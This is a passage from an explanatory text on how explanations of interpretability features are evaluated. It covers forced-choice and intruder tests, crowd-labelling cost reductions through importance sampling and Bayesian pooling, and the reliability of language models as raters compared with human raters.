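The intruder task tests the pattern without an explanation. To test the explanation as well, researchers can use a forced choice, in which the rater reads an explanation and picks which of two texts activates the feature. The three outside annotators in *SAEExplainer* did this for 50 features. One text activated the feature strongly, and the other had a similar meaning but didn't activate it at all. The questions appeared in random order, as did the two texts in each question.

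Because guessing earns half marks, the raw scores look closer together than they are. The last column below estimates how many answers the annotators knew, assuming that they guessed the rest:

| Source of the explanations | Mean score out of 50 | Known, after allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 43.67 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 25 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 13 |
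| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 | 12 |

Activation Oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The Neuronpedia default comes from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model than the two above it.

With only 50 features, the small gaps are uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval is roughly 75% to 94% for the paper's own method and 68% to 90% for Claude, so a different sample of features could reverse their order. The lead of almost 13 features over Neuronpedia's default explanations is much harder to attribute to chance. Using three annotators makes each score depend less on one person, but the sample is still only 50 features.

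As in other tests of explanations, a low score may be due to the feature rather than the explanation, but comparing explanations of the same features removes most of that ambiguity. Every correct text also activates its feature strongly and every wrong one not at all, so an explanation that fits only the strongest activations can still get a perfect score. Adding correct texts from the weaker deciles would show whether the explanation holds across the feature's range.

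### Three measures of the same concepts

It would be reassuring if opinions and tasks ranked methods in the same order. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, collected both. They built ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 concepts for a task, such as judging film reviews, and bases its decision on them. Each concept highlights parts of a text, much as a feature does. They compared these concepts with those from three older methods, using paid participants from the survey site Prolific and three kinds of measure:

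- **Ratings.** Participants saw a concept's three strongest examples and a short summary, then rated it from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility.
- **Intruder detection.** Participants picked the odd one out of four highlighted texts, where guessing gives 25%.
- **Prediction.** Participants read an explanation of the classifier's decision on a text and tried to predict that decision. Only the beer reviews and AG News, a set of news articles, had this test.

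The ratings put ECO-Concept first on all four criteria in all seven tasks. It also came first in every intruder and prediction test:

| Method | Intruder, mean of seven tasks | Intruder, beer | Prediction, beer | Intruder, AG News | Prediction, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 81% | 75% | 98% | 90% | 87% |
| Cockatiel | 73% | 63% | 97% | 77% | 83% |
| Concept-Shap | 59% | 48% | 83% | 68% | 78% |
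| ProtoTEx | 57% | 50% | 95% | 75% | 78% |
| No explanation | – | – | 81% | – | 71% |

Some of these wins are narrow. With 20 concepts and three participants per question, each intruder score for a single task is based on 60 answers. ECO-Concept beat the next method by one answer on two of the seven tasks, which used tweets and scientific citations. It also seems to have beaten Cockatiel by one answer in 60 at predicting the beer decisions.

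Which method is worst depends on the measure. ProtoTEx got the lowest ratings in most tasks. In the intruder test, ProtoTEx came last in three tasks, Concept-Shap came last in three others, and the two tied for last in one. In the beer prediction test, ProtoTEx did almost as well as the best method, although people had found only half of its intruders.

One possible reason is that the explanations included each concept's contribution to the choice between the classes. A participant could add up the contributions and predict the decision without understanding any of the concepts. A good prediction score would then show that the explanation is useful without showing that its concepts are clear.

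The participants also rated their confidence in each prediction, which was a poor guide to accuracy. On the beer reviews, confidence was highest (4.52 out of 5) when people had no explanation, but accuracy was lowest, at 81%. With ECO-Concept's explanations, accuracy was 98% and confidence slightly lower, at 4.45. If the study had measured only confidence, explanations would have seemed useless or even harmful. However, participants first classified the texts without help, so a second look may have raised their accuracy scores.

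Sun and colleagues also used a topic coherence score, an automatic measure from research on topic models. It estimates whether the ten words that activate a concept most strongly form a sensible topic. Within six of the seven tasks, the score never ranked two methods in the opposite order to the human intruder test. In the seventh, hotel reviews, it put Cockatiel just ahead of ECO-Concept (0.49 against 0.48), while people found 77% of ECO-Concept's intruders and 67% of Cockatiel's.

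Coherence scores from different tasks are much harder to compare. Cockatiel's concepts scored 0.41 on film reviews, where people found 83% of the intruders, and 0.50 on scientific citations, where they found 68%. Going by coherence alone, a researcher would have thought the citation concepts were clearer. An automatic score can therefore rank methods well on one dataset and still mislead on the next, so researchers need to collect some human answers for each new kind of text.

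### Cheaper answers from a crowd

The tests so far use a few snippets per feature. For a more complete test of an explanation such as "lizard", researchers could ask people whether each image in a large collection shows a lizard, then correlate the answers with the feature's activation. This would cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and images that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature.

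Labelling the images would also be expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate a cost of about $600 to test one explanation of one neuron, with three people labelling each image. They wanted to test 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs and found two ways to reduce the cost.

The first is to choose the images well. Few images in a general collection show lizards, so a small random sample may contain none, which makes the correlation impossible to estimate. The researchers instead drew images with a probability that depended on the neuron's activation and on a guess about whether the image fits the explanation. They got the guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The images that could affect the correlation most therefore came up most often.

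Such a sample is badly unbalanced, so the calculation has to correct for it. If an image was 100 times more likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling, its answer counts for a hundredth as much. This method, called importance sampling, needed a thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach about the same accuracy.

The second saving comes from handling mistakes better. On five neurons with clear explanations, the crowd workers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. Suppose a concept is rare, with lizards in only 50 of 50,000 images (invented numbers). At that error rate, with one worker per image, about 44 of the lizard images would get a "yes", and so would nearly 6,500 images without a lizard.

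Bayesian pooling combines the workers' answers with an estimate, made beforehand, of how likely the image is to fit. If that prior estimate is *p* and every worker errs independently 13% of the time, then after two "yes" answers the probability that the image really fits is

0.87² × *p* / (0.87² × *p* + 0.13² × (1 − *p*))

Two "yes" answers raise the probability that an image shows a lizard to only 31% if the prior is 1%, but to 98% if the prior is 50%. A majority vote would count the image as a definite lizard either way. The most accurate version took its prior for each image from SigLIP and needed about a fifth as many ratings as simple averaging or voting to reach the same accuracy.

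Together, the two savings cut the cost by a factor of about 150. The final study used 90 images per pair and two workers per image, and cost $720. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and simpler pooling would have cost $108,000. Labelling every image would have cost around $600,000.

The later version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026), reports smaller savings. It gives a factor of 13 for the choice of images and 3 for the pooling, or about 40 together. At that rate, a $720 study would replace one costing about $29,000, so the $108,000 figure is best read as the more optimistic of two estimates.

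The 2025 study compared five methods of explaining neurons in two image models. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron using concepts from a fixed list, came first. But this version of the method learned its explanations from SigLIP, which the study also used to choose the test images and interpret the workers' answers. The researchers also reported results with a flat prior of 1%, which removes SigLIP from the interpretation of the answers. Linear Explanations still came first for both models, but for one of them its lead over the runner-up fell from 0.052 to 0.028. For the other, a different method moved into second place.

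A small panel could also pool its ratings, using control dashboards or planted intruders to estimate how often each rater makes mistakes and giving more weight to those who make fewer. However, the formula assumes that mistakes are random and independent. If everyone mistakes a newt for a lizard, adding workers only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The 13% error rate is also probably too low for difficult concepts, because the researchers measured it on unambiguous ones.

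### Language models as extra raters

Language models can take the same tests as people, so researchers can check whether the models are suitable raters. On the 56 latents in the intruder study, the scores of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The model generally did worse than the person. Paulo and Belrose see this as a good sign, because it suggests that the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

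The choice of human rater can matter as much as the choice of model. On the smaller set of 40 latents, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's scores and 0.69 with the other's. Chance could account for some of that difference with so few latents, but a study with only one human rater might have reported either figure.

A weak judge's scores can also correlate well with human ones. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, barely better than guessing, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores because the few questions it could solve tended to be about the latents that people found clear. A rating study would not have revealed that this judge was failing at most of the task.

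**Agreement among models.** Expander SAEs save storage by letting each latent use only a few of the numbers in the model's activations. The question was whether this made the latents harder to understand. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rate 75 blinded dashboards from 1 to 5 for coherence, three times each:

| Type of SAE | Mean coherence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
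| Ordinary | 3.59 | 3.21 to 3.96 |
| Expander, 200 of 512 numbers per latent | 3.72 | 3.34 to 4.06 |
| Expander, 7 of 512 numbers per latent | 2.83 | 2.43 to 3.27 |

The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.74, so they agreed fairly well about which latents were coherent. The drop for the most compressed SAE is large enough to take seriously. But the test measures only how these two models rate the dashboards. We don't know whether people would see the same patterns or give the same latents a 3.7.

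The six ratings per dashboard aren't independent either. The judges ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question. Different models can also make the same mistakes, because they were trained on much of the same text and receive the same instructions. If both judges rate a dashboard as coherent because all its snippets are computer code, their agreement isn't evidence of a narrower pattern.

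The intruder study leaves open whether models share blind spots. Its four stronger models had correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 with each other, but only 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores, which could mean that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. However, the models answered 100 questions per latent and the person only 10 to 20, so chance affects the human scores more. If the latents' true success rates again have a standard deviation of 25 points, this extra noise could explain most of the gap.

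The main reason to keep asking people for ratings is that they are meant to show whether people can understand a feature. If four models recognise a pattern in Finnish tax law, their agreement doesn't make a feature that responds to that pattern understandable to raters who can't read Finnish.

In the *C²R* study, GPT-5-mini's predictions matched human predictions 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. At that rate, with 15 predictions per latent, GPT-5-mini would differ from a person on about two predictions for every five latents.

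That is enough to change the latents' ranking if nearly all of them score 13, 14 or 15. By a rough calculation, if the human scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 predictions (an assumed value), even so few random mismatches would lower the correlation to about 0.74. The model could then replace people for estimating the average score, but not for ranking latents by clarity.

**One alpha for everyone.** A study with both people and models might be tempted to treat them all as one panel. In this invented example, two people and four models rate five features, and the models always agree:

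| Feature | Person A | Person B | Each of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| H2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| H3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| H4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| H5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Interval alpha for all six raters is 0.78, which many researchers would call acceptable. For the two people alone it is 0.10, and for the models alone it is 1. Only one of the 15 pairs of raters consists of two people, so their disagreement with each other has little effect on the pooled figure. Adding more copies of the same model would raise that figure further.

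The models in this example may still be good judges, since their marks are close to the two people's average. But a reader who saw only the 0.78 would think people could use the scale consistently, and these two couldn't. A mixed study should report alpha for the people first, then alpha for the models, and then compare each model with each person. It should also count repeated answers from one model as coming from a single rater.
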